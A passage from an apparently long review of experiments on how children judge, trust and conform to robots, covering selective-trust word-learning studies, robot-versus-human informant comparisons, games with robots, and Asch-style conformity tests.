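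The adults in Reinecke's study also seem to have considered something besides suffering. They thought mistreatment hurt the robot no more than the toy bear, but wanted a harsher punishment for mistreating the robot. Their punishment ratings averaged 0.37 points lower for the robot than for the boy, and 0.93 points lower for the bear than for the boy. A robot costs more than a teddy bear, which could explain the difference. Reinecke and colleagues acknowledge that their question about what is "okay" can't show whether children valued the robot for its own sake.

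Shen's interviews can separate the two motives better because they recorded participants' reasons. Most of the younger participants objected to hitting a basic phone, but almost none of them gave a reason that concerned the phone itself, as expected if they objected because it was property. With Momo the robot, by contrast, 28 of the 30 younger participants passed a test that required concern for Momo, so property can't be the whole explanation at that age.

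It explains much more of what the teenagers said. Across both ages and both versions of Momo, 60 participants failed the full test, but 36 of them rated the seriousness of hitting it 5 or higher on a nine-point scale. All 36 mentioned human interests, mostly material ones. If Shen had asked only whether hitting was wrong, these participants would have looked much like those who cared about Momo. Stated reasons are an imperfect guide, though, because a teenager may find it less embarrassing to mention a robot's price than its feelings.

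Children can also hold both views at once, as many did in the closet study. Only 7% of the younger participants who met the robot, and none of the teenagers, thought it wrong to own or sell Momo. Their answers about owning and selling pets were nearly the same, yet every one of them passed the full test for hitting a pet.

The two motives lead to different judgments when the owner gives the order. Suppose the tower robot's owner tells it to walk down the stairs, knowing it will fall. A child who cares only about property has little reason to object, because people may break their own things, but a child who thinks the fall would wrong the robot has a reason to side with it. Flanagan and colleagues propose an experiment that varies a device's value and its lifelike features separately. Adding an owner who damages the device, or permits someone else to, would show whether children think the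 owner's consent is enough to make the damage acceptable.

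## Experiments on whom children learn from, robot or human

Children who think it is wrong to shut a robot in a cupboard may still not believe what it tells them. Children learn much of what they know by trusting what other people tell them. OUPblog notes, for example, that they accept that Earth is round and that dinosaurs are extinct because reliable sources have told them so. Psychologists call this "trust in testimony". Over the past decade, researchers have tested whether children extend this trust to robots, usually by having a robot teach them made-up words.

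### How the selective-trust test works

The usual method comes from research on human informants. *Retrospective inferences in selective trust* describes its classic form, in which children watch two informants name familiar objects. One is always right, while the other is always wrong and might call a ball a chair. The experimenter then brings out something the child can't name, such as a garlic press. In some versions, the child first chooses which informant to ask. The informants then give the object different invented names, such as "modi" and "toma", and the child says which is correct. Because the names are invented, the child can't check them and has to rely on what the informants did earlier.

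Preschoolers tend to believe the informant who has been right before. From about age 4, they also favor informants who are older, stronger, more familiar or nicer. So a child's preference for one informant doesn't prove that the child noticed the other's mistakes, unless the experimenters kept everything else about the two equal.

Suppose 20 children choose between a name from an accurate robot and one from an inaccurate robot. If they all guessed, about 10 would pick the accurate robot's name. If 13 pick it, that could easily be luck, since 20 coin tosses give a split at least that uneven about 26% of the time. If 15 pick it, researchers would say that the children chose the accurate robot above chance, since a split at least that uneven happens only about 4% of the time. Because each child had to choose between the two robots, this also means that the children trusted the accurate one more.

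When each child meets only one informant, an experiment can show that children learn from both a robot and a human without showing that they trust the human more. Suppose 30 children hear a new name from a robot, 30 others hear it from a woman, and every child picks from three names on a screen. If the children were guessing, about 10 in each group would pick the informant's name. If 20 follow the robot and 22 follow the woman, both groups are well above chance, but the difference is too small to show that children trust the woman more. About 28 would have to follow her for the difference to be reliable.

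An even split can also be misleading. If 10 children choose a robot's name for an object and 10 choose a woman's, the children may distrust both informants, or they may trust both completely and have no way to decide.

### Choosing between two robots

*What? That's Not a Chair!* (2019), by Geiskkovitch, Thiessen and colleagues, adapted the test for two identical Nao robots called Casey and Taylor. At a daycare center in Winnipeg, 17 children aged 3 to 5 watched the robots name a ball, a car, a dog and a plate, and one robot got every name wrong. Each robot then used the same invented word, such as "ferber", for a different unfamiliar object, and the experimenter asked the child for the ferber. Over four rounds, the children handed over the accurate robot's object 71% of the time, reliably more than the 50% expected from guessing.

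In a harder version of the task, the children showed no clear sign of trusting the accurate robot more. Each robot called a different object a "gilly", and the experimenter then asked for the "cheena", a word neither robot had used. A child who trusts the accurate robot about the gilly should infer that the cheena is the inaccurate robot's object. The children chose the accurate robot's object 43% of the time, which is close to guessing. They may have forgotten by then which robot had made the mistakes, since the two looked and sounded alike. When Geiskkovitch and colleagues later split the results by sex, the 10 boys mostly answered as this reasoning predicts and the 7 girls mostly did the opposite, but the groups were too small to establish a difference between boys and girls.

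The robots also gave the children conflicting instructions. When it was time to clean up, one told the child to put the basket of toys on a red sheet of paper and the other said a white one. The first time, 8 children followed the accurate robot and 9 the inaccurate one. The second time, 4 followed the accurate robot and 13 the inaccurate one. Geiskkovitch and colleagues report neither result as reliable, although a binomial test on the 13–4 split gives a p-value of about 0.05. If anything, the children leaned toward the inaccurate robot, which had called a ball a chair. Perhaps they saw no connection between knowing words and knowing where a basket belongs. The experiment had only 17 children, too few to show whether a robot's mistakes make children less willing to do as it says.

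A robot's attentiveness, as well as its accuracy, can affect whether children believe it. In *Young children treat robots as informants* (2016), Breazeal, Harris and colleagues introduced 17 preschoolers from the Boston area to two furry robots, neither of which had made any mistakes. Hidden operators controlled the robots' speech. One robot looked at whoever was talking, while the other made similar movements at random times, so it often seemed not to be listening. When the experimenter produced a strange animal and asked which robot might know its name, 14 of the 17 children chose the attentive one. The robots then gave different names for the animal. Eleven children accepted the attentive robot's name, 3 accepted the other's, and 3 accepted neither or gave no answer.

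The children didn't seem to like the attentive robot more. They gave each robot about 2.4 of their five stickers on average, and most wanted to play with both again "a lot". Breazeal and colleagues conclude that the children treated the attentive robot as a better informant without preferring it as a companion, though the sample was too small to rule out a modest difference in liking. If a study compares an obedient robot with a disobedient one, and the obedient robot also looks at people when they speak, children may believe it for that reason alone.

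Children's beliefs about a robot's mind may also affect how much they trust it. In *A Human-like Mind Improves Preschoolers Trust in Robots*, Brink and Wellman (2018) report two experiments in which 102 three-year-olds learned new names from a pair of social robots or a pair of inanimate machines. The children trusted an accurate robot over an inaccurate one, and this preference was stronger if they believed the devices had psychological agency. The British Psychological Society's account of the 2020 journal version gives choosing to move and thinking for themselves as examples of this agency. BOLD's *The social robot teacher*, an article on Brink's work, describes agency as apparently the biggest influence on whether children trusted the accurate robot.

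This correlation could also arise because three-year-olds who pay close attention to the robots both notice which one makes mistakes and form a richer idea of what the robots can do. A later experiment with older children, the word-guessing game described below, found no link between perceived agency and trust.

### Choosing between a robot and a human

A child choosing whether to learn from a robot or a person may have to weigh what each one knows against which one is human. In *People Do Not Always Know Best* (2023), Baumann, Goldman and colleagues showed Canadian preschoolers a robot that named familiar objects correctly and a human who named them incorrectly. Five-year-olds preferred to learn new names from the robot, while three-year-olds showed no reliable preference. Whether the robot was humanoid or shaped like a small truck made little difference.

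Three-year-olds can tell an accurate informant from an inaccurate one, as they did with two robots in Brink and Wellman's experiments. Their even split between an accurate robot and an inaccurate human therefore suggests that something drew them to the human and roughly cancelled out the effect of the robot's better record. *Children Selectively Trust Informative Gestures from Non-Agentic Robots* (2026), a newer conference abstract by Goldman, Poulin-Dubois and Baumann, reports a similar pattern with informants that didn't speak. Three-year-olds noticed which informant was accurate but hesitated to side with a competent robot over an incompetent human. Five-year-olds sided with accurate robots that showed very little agency. The abstract gives no sample sizes or percentages, so it adds only modest support.

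*Younger, not older, children trust an inaccurate human informant more* (Li and Yow, 2024) reports an experiment with 120 children aged 3 to 5 in Singapore. Each child met only one informant, either a Nao robot or a woman, who named familiar objects accurately or inaccurately and then named new ones. According to Asia Research News' *Robots versus humans*, the woman matched her movements to the robot's, and a separate experimenter asked the questions so that children wouldn't feel they had to agree with the informant. The children trusted the accurate robot about as much as the accurate woman. When the informant had been wrong, children above the median age of about four and a half distrusted both alike, but the younger ones were more willing to believe the woman than the robot.

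In *When Is It Right for a Robot to Be Wrong?*, Stower, Kappas and Sommer (2024) showed 111 children aged 3 to 6 online videos of a robot and a human naming objects. When only one of the two had been reliable, the children preferred the reliable one's names for new objects. When both had been reliable, the children tended to favor the robot.

| Study | The children's options | Younger children | Older children |
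|---|---|---|---|
| Baumann and colleagues | Accurate robot or inaccurate human | Age 3: no preference | Age 5: preferred the robot |
| Goldman and colleagues | Accurate silent robot or inaccurate human | Age 3: hesitated to choose the robot | Age 5: preferred the robot |
| Li and Yow | Believe or reject one inaccurate informant | Under about 4½: trusted the human more | Over about 4½: distrusted both alike |
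| Li and Yow | Believe or reject one accurate informant | Trusted both alike | Trusted both alike |
| Stower, Kappas and Sommer | Reliable robot or reliable human | Ages 3 to 6 together: leaned toward the robot | (same group) |

These results conflict less than they seem to. The advantage for humans appears among the youngest children, and only when the human has been wrong. The advantage for robots appears when both informants have been right, in a group that includes children up to 6. Li and Yow suggest that younger children rely more on who an informant is, and older children more on what the informant knows. A three-year-old may forgive a person for calling a ball a book, because people are familiar and usually helpful, but not forgive a robot for the same mistake.

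This explains why children favor humans less as they get older, but not why they would favor a robot. Some may expect a machine to know more, and others may find the robot more interesting. PsyPost's *Young children are more likely to trust information from robots over humans* mentions this novelty effect as a limitation of the videos and suggests longer studies to test whether the trust lasts. The design of the test probably matters too. Li and Yow asked whether children would believe each accurate informant, and most children can say yes to both. Stower, Kappas and Sommer made children choose between them, so even a slight preference for the robot could decide the answer.

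The children may also have differed in how familiar they were with robots and other talking machines. Li and Yow published their paper in 2024 but collected the data in 2017 and 2018. They expect children to trust robots more as they gain experience with smart machines. This is still a guess, because no experiment in this group followed the same children as they gained that experience. The children in Singapore also differed from the other samples in many ways besides when they were tested.

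### Mistakes, apologies and tricks

Outside the laboratory, few informants are always right or always wrong. In *School-age children are more skeptical of inaccurate robots than adults*, Flanagan, Georgiou and colleagues (2024) studied how children respond when an accurate informant starts making mistakes. Over Zoom, 168 children aged 4 to 7 played a word-guessing game with either a Nao robot or a woman called Anne, both on prerecorded video. In each of eight rounds, the partner suggested one of three invented names for an unfamiliar object, the child picked one, and the screen showed whether the choice was right. The partner was right in the first four rounds and wrong in the last four.

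After each wrong answer, the partner reacted in one of three ways. A mistaken partner said, "oops I made a mistake." An apologetic partner added, "I am so sorry." An uncooperative partner pointed and said, "ha ha I told you the wrong one." The two kinds of partner and three reactions made six groups of 28 children. Another 168 adults played the same game online. The table shows the percentage of players who accepted the partner's suggestion at different points, where guessing would give 33%. The ranges run from the least to the most trusting of the six groups.

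| Point in the game | Children | Adults |
|---|---|---|
| Before any feedback | 61% (woman), 62% (robot) | 82% (woman), 80% (robot) |
| After one wrong answer | 57–68% | 75–96% |
| After two wrong answers | 7–43% | 39–64% |
| After three wrong answers | 11–25% | 32–46% |

Most children believed an unfamiliar robot before it had shown that it knew anything. They trusted the robot and the woman about equally while both were accurate, and most kept trusting after a single wrong answer, but trust fell sharply after two. Flanagan and colleagues found no reliable overall difference between the robot and the woman at this stage either.

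The children reacted more strongly when the partner meant to mislead them. After two wrong answers, the odds that a child would accept an uncooperative partner's suggestion were about 70% lower than for a mistaken partner. The uncooperative partner's taunt implies that it knew the right name and chose to give another, so children had reason to doubt its goodwill but not its knowledge. Losing social trust in a partner can apparently stop children from accepting its facts. But children chose the partner's suggestion reliably less often than if they were guessing only when the partner was the uncooperative woman. Only 2 of 28 accepted her suggestion after two wrong answers, and 3 of 28 did after three. In the other five groups, children accepted the suggestion about as often as if they were guessing, which could mean that they ignored the partner or that they distrusted it.

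Children aged 6 and 7 were generally less trusting than those aged 4 and 5, even when the partner was accurate. Flanagan and colleagues suggest that schoolchildren take a word game more seriously because adults now assess their reading. The older children were especially unforgiving of a robot that admitted a mistake without apologising. They trusted a robot that apologised more than a woman who gave the same apology. The researchers think older children may see a person's apology as mere politeness but a robot's as sincere, because they don't expect machines to be polite.

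This result about apologies is tentative. The odds that an older child would trust the apologetic robot were about 3.3 times those for the apologetic woman, but the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 1.1 to 10. Flanagan and colleagues also ran this analysis in place of the one they had planned, and they describe it as exploratory. A robot that apologizes may keep a seven-year-old's trust a little longer, but someone would have to repeat the experiment to be confident of that.

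Adults kept more of their trust than six- and seven-year-olds did. Once the errors began, the share of suggestions accepted fell by 33 percentage points among adults and by 45 points among the six- and seven-year-olds. The drop for four- and five-year-olds was between the two and didn't differ reliably from either. Adults also didn't reliably distinguish between an accident and a deliberate trick, even though they recognised the uncooperative partner's bad intentions. Experience may have taught them that an informant who is wrong a few times will often be right again. They also played alone and unsupervised, while an experimenter announced each result to the children, which could have made the partner's errors harder for them to overlook.

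After the game, everyone answered questions about what the partner could do. Children who thought the robot knew the answers to many questions trusted it more, but those who thought it could think or tell good from bad did not. Adults who credited the robot with such abilities trusted it less. Brink and Wellman's three-year-olds had shown the opposite pattern. The results may differ because choosing the better of two robots is different from deciding whether to believe the only one available, or the link Brink and Wellman found may have been weaker than it looked.

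### A robot with a mind, a heart or a body

Researchers can test more directly how a robot's supposed mind influences children by telling them what kind of mind it has. Grigoreva Crean and Tasimi (2025), in *The Minds That Matter*, did this in three studies with 287 children aged 6 to 9. The children saw pictures of Nao robots that differed only in color. The experimenter said that one robot could understand things with its *mind*, which included remembering, making choices and talking. Another could feel things in its *heart*, including love and sadness, and knew "what's nice and what's mean". A third could feel hunger, pain and tiredness in its *body*. A control robot could do none of these things.

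In the first two studies, the children only rated the robots. The second was the more careful of the two because the experimenter also said what each robot could not do and checked that the children had understood. These are the average ratings from its 96 children, on a scale from 0 ("not at all") to 3 ("a lot"):

| Question | Mind | Heart | Body | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How smart is it? | 2.28 | 1.51 | 1.34 | 0.79 |
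| How much would you like to learn from it? | 2.02 | 1.62 | 1.51 | 0.99 |
| How nice is it? | 1.94 | 2.45 | 2.02 | 1.56 |
| How much would you want to be its friend? | 2.03 | 1.98 | 1.75 | 1.27 |

Children distinguished more clearly between being smart and being nice as they got older. From about 7, they rated the Mind robot as smarter and the Heart robot as nicer. The experimenter had just told them that the Heart robot knew what was nice, which may have suggested the answer. Grigoreva Crean and Tasimi found that the ratings didn't depend on how soon the question about niceness followed the description, which makes it less likely that the description influenced the ratings but doesn't rule it out.

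Only the last study, with 96 other children, tested trust. Half heard pairs of robots give different invented names for an object and chose which name to believe. From about age seven and a half, children chose the Mind robot's names over the Heart robot's more often than chance, and this preference grew with age.

The other half heard that the robots had put different numbers of stickers, toys and cookies in a box for children who had none. The experimenter asked which robot's example they would follow. At every age, they were about as likely to choose the Mind robot as the Heart robot. From about eight and a half, children preferred the Mind robot to the Body robot in both tasks combined, but they showed no reliable preference between the Heart robot and the Body robot at any age. The Heart robot, which they considered nicest, therefore had no advantage even when the question was about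 generosity.

The sharing task may have given children little chance to show a preference. The experimenter never said how many stickers any robot gave, so a child who admired the Heart robot had to agree to match an unknown amount. Following an example of generosity also differs from trusting someone to keep a promise or a secret. The trust study used the earlier descriptions, which left out what each robot couldn't do, so some children may have assumed that the Mind robot had feelings too.

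A robot would need two abilities to refuse a harmful order for moral reasons, and the descriptions give each robot only one of them. The Mind robot can make choices, and the Heart robot knows what is mean. If an adult told each robot to knock down the tower, children might think that the Mind robot could refuse but wouldn't see why it should, and that the Heart robot would know the order was mean but have to obey it anyway. Grigoreva Crean and Tasimi didn't test this, but their method would make it easy to do so.

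### Trust in knowledge and trust in goodwill

Researchers outside the word-learning tradition often use "trust" in other senses, such as whether a child would tell a robot a secret. *A Meta-analysis on Children's Trust in Social Robots* (Stower, Calvo-Barajas and colleagues, 2021) combined 20 studies in which children met a physical robot, including those by Breazeal and Geiskkovitch. The studies measured competence trust by whether children accepted the robot's names for things, followed its instructions or found it helpful. They measured social trust mainly by what children were willing to tell the robot about themselves and whether they thought it could keep a secret.

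In their meta-analysis, Stower and colleagues tested whether children trust a robot more when it seems more human. For each study, they compared a more human-like condition with a more machine-like one and expressed the difference as *d*, the gap between the two averages in standard deviations. A *d* of 0.2 is conventionally considered small. When they analysed each kind of trust separately, human-likeness had no reliable effect on social trust (*d* = 0.18) or competence trust (*d* = 0.17). When they analysed both together, the result for social trust stayed the same, but the estimate for competence trust became reliably negative (*d* = −0.26).

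Stower and colleagues treat this as tentative evidence that children have less confidence in the abilities of more human-like robots, perhaps because such robots raise expectations they can't meet. But the estimate changes sign when the statistical model changes, so it isn't a good basis for that conclusion. Most of the studies were also far too small. A typical study that compared separate groups had about 34 to 40 children and roughly an 11% chance of detecting an effect as small as the average one. An 80% chance would have required about 500 children in each group.

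In the separate analysis of competence trust, children trusted robots that made errors *more* than robots that didn't. This seems to contradict the word-learning experiments, in which children consistently put less trust in a robot that had been wrong. But the result came from only three effect sizes and disappeared in the combined analysis.

The meta-analysis is more useful for its distinction between social trust and competence trust than for its averages, but the distinction is hard to apply. Stower and colleagues classed children's compliance with the clean-up suggestions in Winnipeg as a measure of social trust, but classed following a robot's instructions in another study as a measure of competence trust. A child might do what a robot says because it seems to know best, because it seems to mean well, or out of a habit of obeying, and counting how many children comply doesn't show which.

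### Inaccurate robots and disobedient ones

None of these trust experiments varied whether a robot obeyed. The robot that called a ball a chair hadn't defied anyone, and for all the children knew it was doing its best. If children judged the tower robot only by its past accuracy, its refusal to knock down the tower would not affect whether they believed it about the blue block.

Children probably wouldn't judge it only by that record, because the uncooperative partner's deliberate wrong answers reduced trust more than honest mistakes did. Flanagan and colleagues describe that partner as essentially refusing to play with the child or help the child learn. But nobody had ordered it to help, and it misled the child, whereas the tower robot's refusal would protect a child. If trust depends on goodwill, children might trust a robot less after it refuses to help them with a puzzle and more after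 it refuses to break their tower, even though it disobeyed both times.

Lemaignan and colleagues came closest to studying disobedience directly. According to the meta-analysis, they compared robots that got lost, made a mistake or disobeyed during a game with children aged 4 and 5. The children saw the disobedient robot as less human-like than the other two. They may have taken its disobedience as a sign that it wasn't working, rather than that it had a will of its own. The researchers measured how engaged the children were and how human-like they found the robot, but not whether they trusted it. The direct evidence on trust in robots that refuse orders comes from adults.

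## Games and conformity tests of how children act with robots

Games and conformity tests show what children do when they could lose something by trusting a robot, or when a robot contradicts what they can see or already believe. A child loses nothing by accepting a robot's wrong name for a garlic press or by answering an interviewer's questions, and children don't always act on what they tell interviewers. *My Doll Says It's OK* (Williams, Breazeal and colleagues, 2018) describes a boy who never went along with a talking doll and often scolded it for being wrong, but then told the researchers that it always told the truth.

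### Following a partner's guesses

In *Shall I Trust You?* (2020), Di Dio, Manzi and colleagues had 94 children in Milan, aged 3, 5, 7 and 9, play a guessing game with a Nao robot and, on another day, with an adult. An experimenter hid a doll under one of two boxes while a board blocked the players' view. The partner guessed first, then the child. At first the partner was always right. Once the child had copied its guess three times in a row, or after ten rounds, the partner began guessing wrong. When the child had stopped copying for three rounds, or after ten more, the partner guessed right again. The researchers measured how long the child took to start copying, stop, and start again, and turned each measurement into a trust score from 0 to 8.

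Children were about 1.2 points slower to resume copying than they had been to start, and three-year-olds copied more readily than any older group. Whether the partner was a robot or an adult made no reliable difference in any phase. The same children thought the robot could see, hear and know less than the adult, so their play didn't reflect their beliefs about its mind.

The paper also reports that three-year-olds trusted the adult more and seven-year-olds trusted the robot more, which would fit some of the word-learning results. This pattern appeared only after the researchers adjusted for theory of mind, the ability to understand that someone else's belief can be false. Nearly all the seven- and nine-year-olds passed the theory-of-mind test, so the adjustment depends almost entirely on data from the younger children. The evidence for the three-year-olds' preference is also weaker than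 the paper suggests. The difference was 1.04 points with a standard error of 0.67, which gives a p-value of about 12%, not the reported 5% or less. The paper also links trust to how securely children are attached to their parents, but only 9 of the 120 correlations it lists were significant, and chance alone would produce about 6.

The game may not measure trust at all. The partner couldn't see the doll either, so a partner who was right every time was just lucky. Children who did better on the theory-of-mind test copied less, perhaps because they realised this. A partner who is always wrong is also as useful as one who is always right, because there are only two boxes and the child can pick the other one. A nine-year-old who stopped copying may have worked that out. The children also had little at stake, since they all received the same stickers at the end.

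### Risking bricks on a robot

In *Cooperation Through Indirect Reciprocity in Child-Robot Interactions*, Neto, Pires and colleagues (2025) adapted the Stag Hunt, a standard problem in game theory, for 131 children aged 8 to 10 at a school in Western Europe. The child and a small toy robot called Dash each started with three LEGO bricks, which they could lose, and decided whether to play them all or keep them all. The children added the bricks they ended up with to a tower that everyone was building together.

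| | Robot plays its bricks | Robot keeps its bricks |
|---|---|---|
| Child plays | Child gets 5, robot gets 5 | Child gets 0, robot gets 3 |
| Child keeps | Child gets 3, robot gets 0 | Child gets 3, robot gets 3 |

A child who keeps the bricks is certain to have three. A child who plays them gets five if the robot also plays and none if it doesn't, so playing gives the child more bricks on average only if the robot is more than 60% likely to play.

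Before deciding, each child watched the robot play one round with another child, whom the researchers had privately asked to play. For half the participants, the robot said "I will play" and moved its bricks forward. For the other half, it said "I will not play" and stayed where it was, so that child lost all three bricks. Of the 58 participants who had seen the robot share, 81% then played their bricks, compared with 36% of the 58 who had seen it refuse.

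This result comes closest to showing that a robot's conduct, rather than its accuracy, changes how far children trust it, because the robot hadn't named anything or made any factual claim that could turn out wrong. The difference is also too large for chance to explain. The child in each demonstration was the previous participant, and 15 of these children ignored the researcher's request and kept their bricks. Neto and colleagues dropped 15 participants as a result, but the paper doesn't make clear whether these were the children who disobeyed or the ones who watched them. Even if all 15 had gone against the main pattern, the gap between the groups would still have been about 28 percentage points.

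The children's reasons are harder to establish. Neto and colleagues interpret the result as indirect reciprocity, the tendency to help those who have helped others. But a child who felt no goodwill toward the robot would have made the same choices if they expected it to repeat its earlier behavior. The researchers acknowledge that a Stag Hunt mixes trust and reciprocity, and suggest studying them separately in other games. One way would be to let children give the robot something when its next move can't affect them.

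The robot that said "I will not play" refused but didn't disobey, because nobody had ordered it to play. Its refusal also made a child lose three bricks. Refusing never protected anyone in this game, so the result doesn't indicate how children would treat a robot that refused to knock over their tower. Still, 36% of the children risked their bricks on a robot they had just watched let another child down, so some children are forgiving, or at least willing to gamble. Neto and colleagues suggest that the novelty of the robot may have helped, and that some children may have thought two extra bricks worth the risk of losing three.

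Neto and colleagues then used the two percentages to simulate a robot that learns from children's responses, playing each simulated child once. If the robot shared last time, sharing again gets it an average of 4.05 bricks (81% of five), more than the three it gets for keeping them. But if it kept its bricks last time, sharing next gets it only 1.8 on average, so it may wrongly learn that keeping them is better. Two of the three learning algorithms overcame this and shared in more than 90% of rounds, while the third shared in about 60%. These figures assume that all children respond as the children at one school did in a single round.

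### Robots that need help or don't understand

A robot can admit a weakness without losing children's trust. In *Can You Help Me?* (2026), Flanagan, Zhang and colleagues had 100 children aged 6 to 10 in Chicago hunt for gold in a tablet game alongside a robot called Misty, which ran on a large language model without a hidden operator. Four times, the robot said that its camera had stopped working or that it didn't know which square to pick. It then asked half the children for help and told the others it would guess. Half of each group also heard it say that it was scared or stressed.

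Children later rated the robot's honesty and trustworthiness at an average of 2.72 out of 3 if it had asked for help and 2.43 if it hadn't. Children who heard the robot express emotions also felt closer to it if it asked for help (2.56 against 2.06). Complaining of stress and then carrying on alone did not make the robot more popular, and Flanagan and colleagues compare such a robot to a person who constantly complains but never asks for support.

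They attribute the extra trust to the robot's vulnerability. But asking for help also gave the children some control. In the practice round, at least, the robot did what the child suggested, while the other robot made its own choice. Children in the design sessions described earlier mostly wanted to stay in charge, so the children in this study may have preferred a robot that took their advice. Experimenters could separate these explanations by having a robot ask for help and then ignore the answer.

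The difference also appeared only in what the children said. When the game was over, the robot said it needed to sleep and asked for its charging pad, which lay partly hidden on another table. Children who had heard the robot ask for help during the game were no more likely to fetch the pad than the others. Older children fetched it more often, but possibly only because they could read the label.

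In *Calling for Backup* (2026), Parreira, Rocha and colleagues studied a robot that didn't do what children told it. Fifty-nine children in Portugal, aged 8 to 10, watched videos and chatted with a robot called Simon. Simon then asked each child to stay seated and tell it to call the researcher. When the child did so, Simon replied, "Sorry I do not understand." It gave the same reply to the next two attempts and complied with the fourth.

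The children repeated the command, simplified it, spoke more slowly or more sternly, and sometimes added "please". They looked confused at first, and by the third failure they looked frustrated. Many stopped talking to Simon and looked around for the researcher, sometimes after the first failure. Adults in an earlier version of the experiment mostly gave up only after the third failure, and they didn't look for the researcher. Parreira and colleagues think the children behaved sensibly, because the children wanted the researcher to come back and Simon was only a way to make that happen.

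None of this reliably changed how the children rated Simon's competence, trustworthiness or pleasantness. However, they gave their second ratings after Simon had finally done as they asked and the researcher had returned. Simon had also seemed unable to understand the command, so this was a malfunction rather than a refusal. A child might react very differently to a robot that said it understood but would not obey.

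### Giving way to robots' wrong answers

Researchers have also studied whether children do what robots ask. Children often go along with small requests, which give them little reason to refuse. *Children Comply with a Robot's Indirect Requests* (Kennedy, Baxter and Belpaeme) reports that children generally did what a robot hinted they should do during a lesson. *Children conform, adults resist* (Vollmer, Read and colleagues, 2018) tested whether children would go along with robots even when that meant contradicting what they could see.

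The conformity tests used a method that the psychologist Solomon Asch introduced in 1951. A screen shows one line and three comparison lines, and everyone at the table says aloud which of the three is the same length as the first. The answer is easy to see. But everyone except the real participant is working with the experimenter, and they all give the same wrong answer on 12 of the 18 rounds. Asch's participants, who were male college students, went along with the group on 32% of those 12 rounds.

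At a school in Plymouth, England, 22 children aged 7 to 9 took the test with three Nao robots, and 21 took it without them. Children who heard the robots' wrong answers made more mistakes than children who took the test alone, and 74% of those mistakes matched what the robots had said. When the robots answered correctly, their presence made no reliable difference. This suggests that the robots influenced the children and didn't merely distract them.

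The effect was smaller than the paper's title might suggest. The test of the 74% figure implies about 64 mistakes in 264 answers, so the children were right most of the time and gave the robots' wrong answer in fewer than one in five of those rounds. Some of those matches would have been ordinary errors that agreed with the robots by chance.

Vollmer and colleagues also tested 60 adults in three groups of 20. Adults who sat with three people made more mistakes when those people were wrong, and 83% of the mistakes matched the group's answer. Adults who sat with three small robots did about as well as those who took the test alone, so they apparently did not conform to the robots.

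The children and adults took the test under different conditions. The adults were paid volunteers at a university who read on an information sheet that the study was about visual discrimination in humans and robots. The children took it at school and were told it was an "eye test", which may have made them wonder whether their own eyes were at fault. In the University of Plymouth's *Robots have power to significantly influence children's opinions*, a member of the team suggests that children may have more affinity with robots than adults do. This is possible, but the researchers acknowledge in the paper that they don't know how participants perceived the robots.

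The experiment also had no group of children who took the test with other people, because it is hard to get several children to act convincingly. It therefore can't show whether robots influence children as much as humans do. Research on imitation gives no clear answer either. Hoehl and colleagues cite one study in which children aged 3 to 6 copied a person's inefficient way of using a tool more than a robot's, and another in which five-year-olds copied both about equally.

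### A doll that said it was OK

Williams and colleagues tested a talking doll that gave children bad moral advice, whereas Vollmer's robots gave wrong answers about lines. The researchers first asked 40 children aged 4 to 10 whether five acts were OK. Teasing and hitting another child broke moral rules, while the other three, such as standing up during story time, broke conventional ones. Twelve of the children then played tic-tac-toe with My Friend Cayla, an internet-connected doll whose speech a researcher secretly controlled. Another 14 played with an adult, and 14 had no partner. The children then answered the questions again, and those with a partner first heard the doll or adult say that each act was OK.

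Children who heard the adult changed more of their answers about conventional rules to "OK" than children who had no partner, but not reliably more of their answers about moral rules. Those who heard the doll changed more of their answers about moral rules, but not reliably more about conventional ones. Williams and colleagues found this surprising, because children are usually easier to talk out of conventional rules than moral ones. In the story experiments described earlier, most young children kept to the rule against hitting even when a mother allowed it.

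The result is too weak to show that a doll can change children's moral judgments. It comes from 12 children who answered two moral questions each, with a p-value of 0.033. The researchers ran six such comparisons, and after the usual correction for that number, only the adult's overall influence would remain significant. They also never compared the doll directly with the adult. Some children may just have been testing the doll. One stared at it when it said that teasing was OK, disagreed, and then answered "OK" to the next three questions.

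Thirty-one of the children took a second test. A researcher gave each child a box containing a treat, said not to look inside, and left the room for up to five minutes. Twelve children waited with the adult and eight with the doll, while others waited alone. Once a minute, the adult or the doll encouraged the child to look, at first mentioning only a surprise but finally saying, "Look inside the box and let's see the treat." Eight children opened the box, six of whom were with the adult. Those with the doll waited an average of 4 minutes 58 seconds, about as long as those who were alone.

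With only eight children, the experiment can't rule out that the doll would persuade some. Even if none of them had opened the box, the true rate could plausibly be as high as a third. The adult's success also doesn't show that people are generally more persuasive than dolls, because an adult has some authority to say it would be OK to look, and a toy that looks and sounds like a toddler doesn't.

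One child told the doll, "No Cayla, you're being very naughty," moved the box out of its reach and reminded it that they had to wait. Williams and colleagues suggest that some children treated Cayla as a younger child who hadn't learned the rules. The researcher had given the order to the child, so Cayla hadn't disobeyed anyone. But this child seems to have thought that the order applied to the doll too, and that a doll could be naughty for encouraging someone to disobey.

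### Why giving in isn't the same as trusting

A child may repeat a robot's wrong answer because the child thinks the robot might know better (informational influence) or because disagreeing in front of everyone is uncomfortable (normative influence). Only informational influence involves trust in the robot's competence. The lines in Asch's conformity test are easy to judge so that people have little reason to rely on anyone else's eyesight.

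Experiments with human groups show that children can go along with an answer they don't believe. *Social conformity persists at least one day in 6-year-old children* describes work by Haun and Tomasello in which four-year-olds went along with a group more often when they had to speak in public than when they could point in private. In another experiment, by Corriveau and Harris, children repeated a wrong answer that several adults had given about which line was longest, but relied on their own judgment when they needed the longest one to build a bridge for a toy rabbit. The children in Plymouth always answered aloud, so nobody knows whether they would have relied on their own judgment in a practical task like this.

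Informational influence probably matters more when a problem is difficult. In *Persuasion, pride and prejudice* (2026), González-Oliveras, Engwall and Majlesi report on 22 Swedish students, with an average age of 16.5, who solved a geometry problem with a robot. The right answer was that one angle was twice another, and all the students had given evidence that they knew how to find it. The robot insisted that the angle was four times as large. Three students agreed at once and 11 more agreed after a debate, while eight held out. Among those who gave in, uncertainty and trust in the robot's information seemed to rise together during the debate, so some may have come to believe it. But the robot ended by asking whether they should agree on its answer or the student's, and a tired or polite student might have chosen the robot's to finish the conversation. The study also had no comparison group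 that debated with a person.

Two experimenters were in the room with these students, and one was present throughout the test in Plymouth. An adult can influence a child without commenting on the answer. The Plymouth experimenter called the robots by name, made eye contact with them as well as with the child, and wrote down their wrong answers without objecting, so a seven-year-old might reasonably have concluded that the adult thought those answers were fine. The way a robot is introduced can also matter. In *Effects of Framing a Robot as a Social Agent*, Kory Westlund, Martinez and colleagues (2016) found subtle differences in how young children behaved in a ten-minute game, depending on whether someone had introduced the robot as a social agent or as something like a machine.

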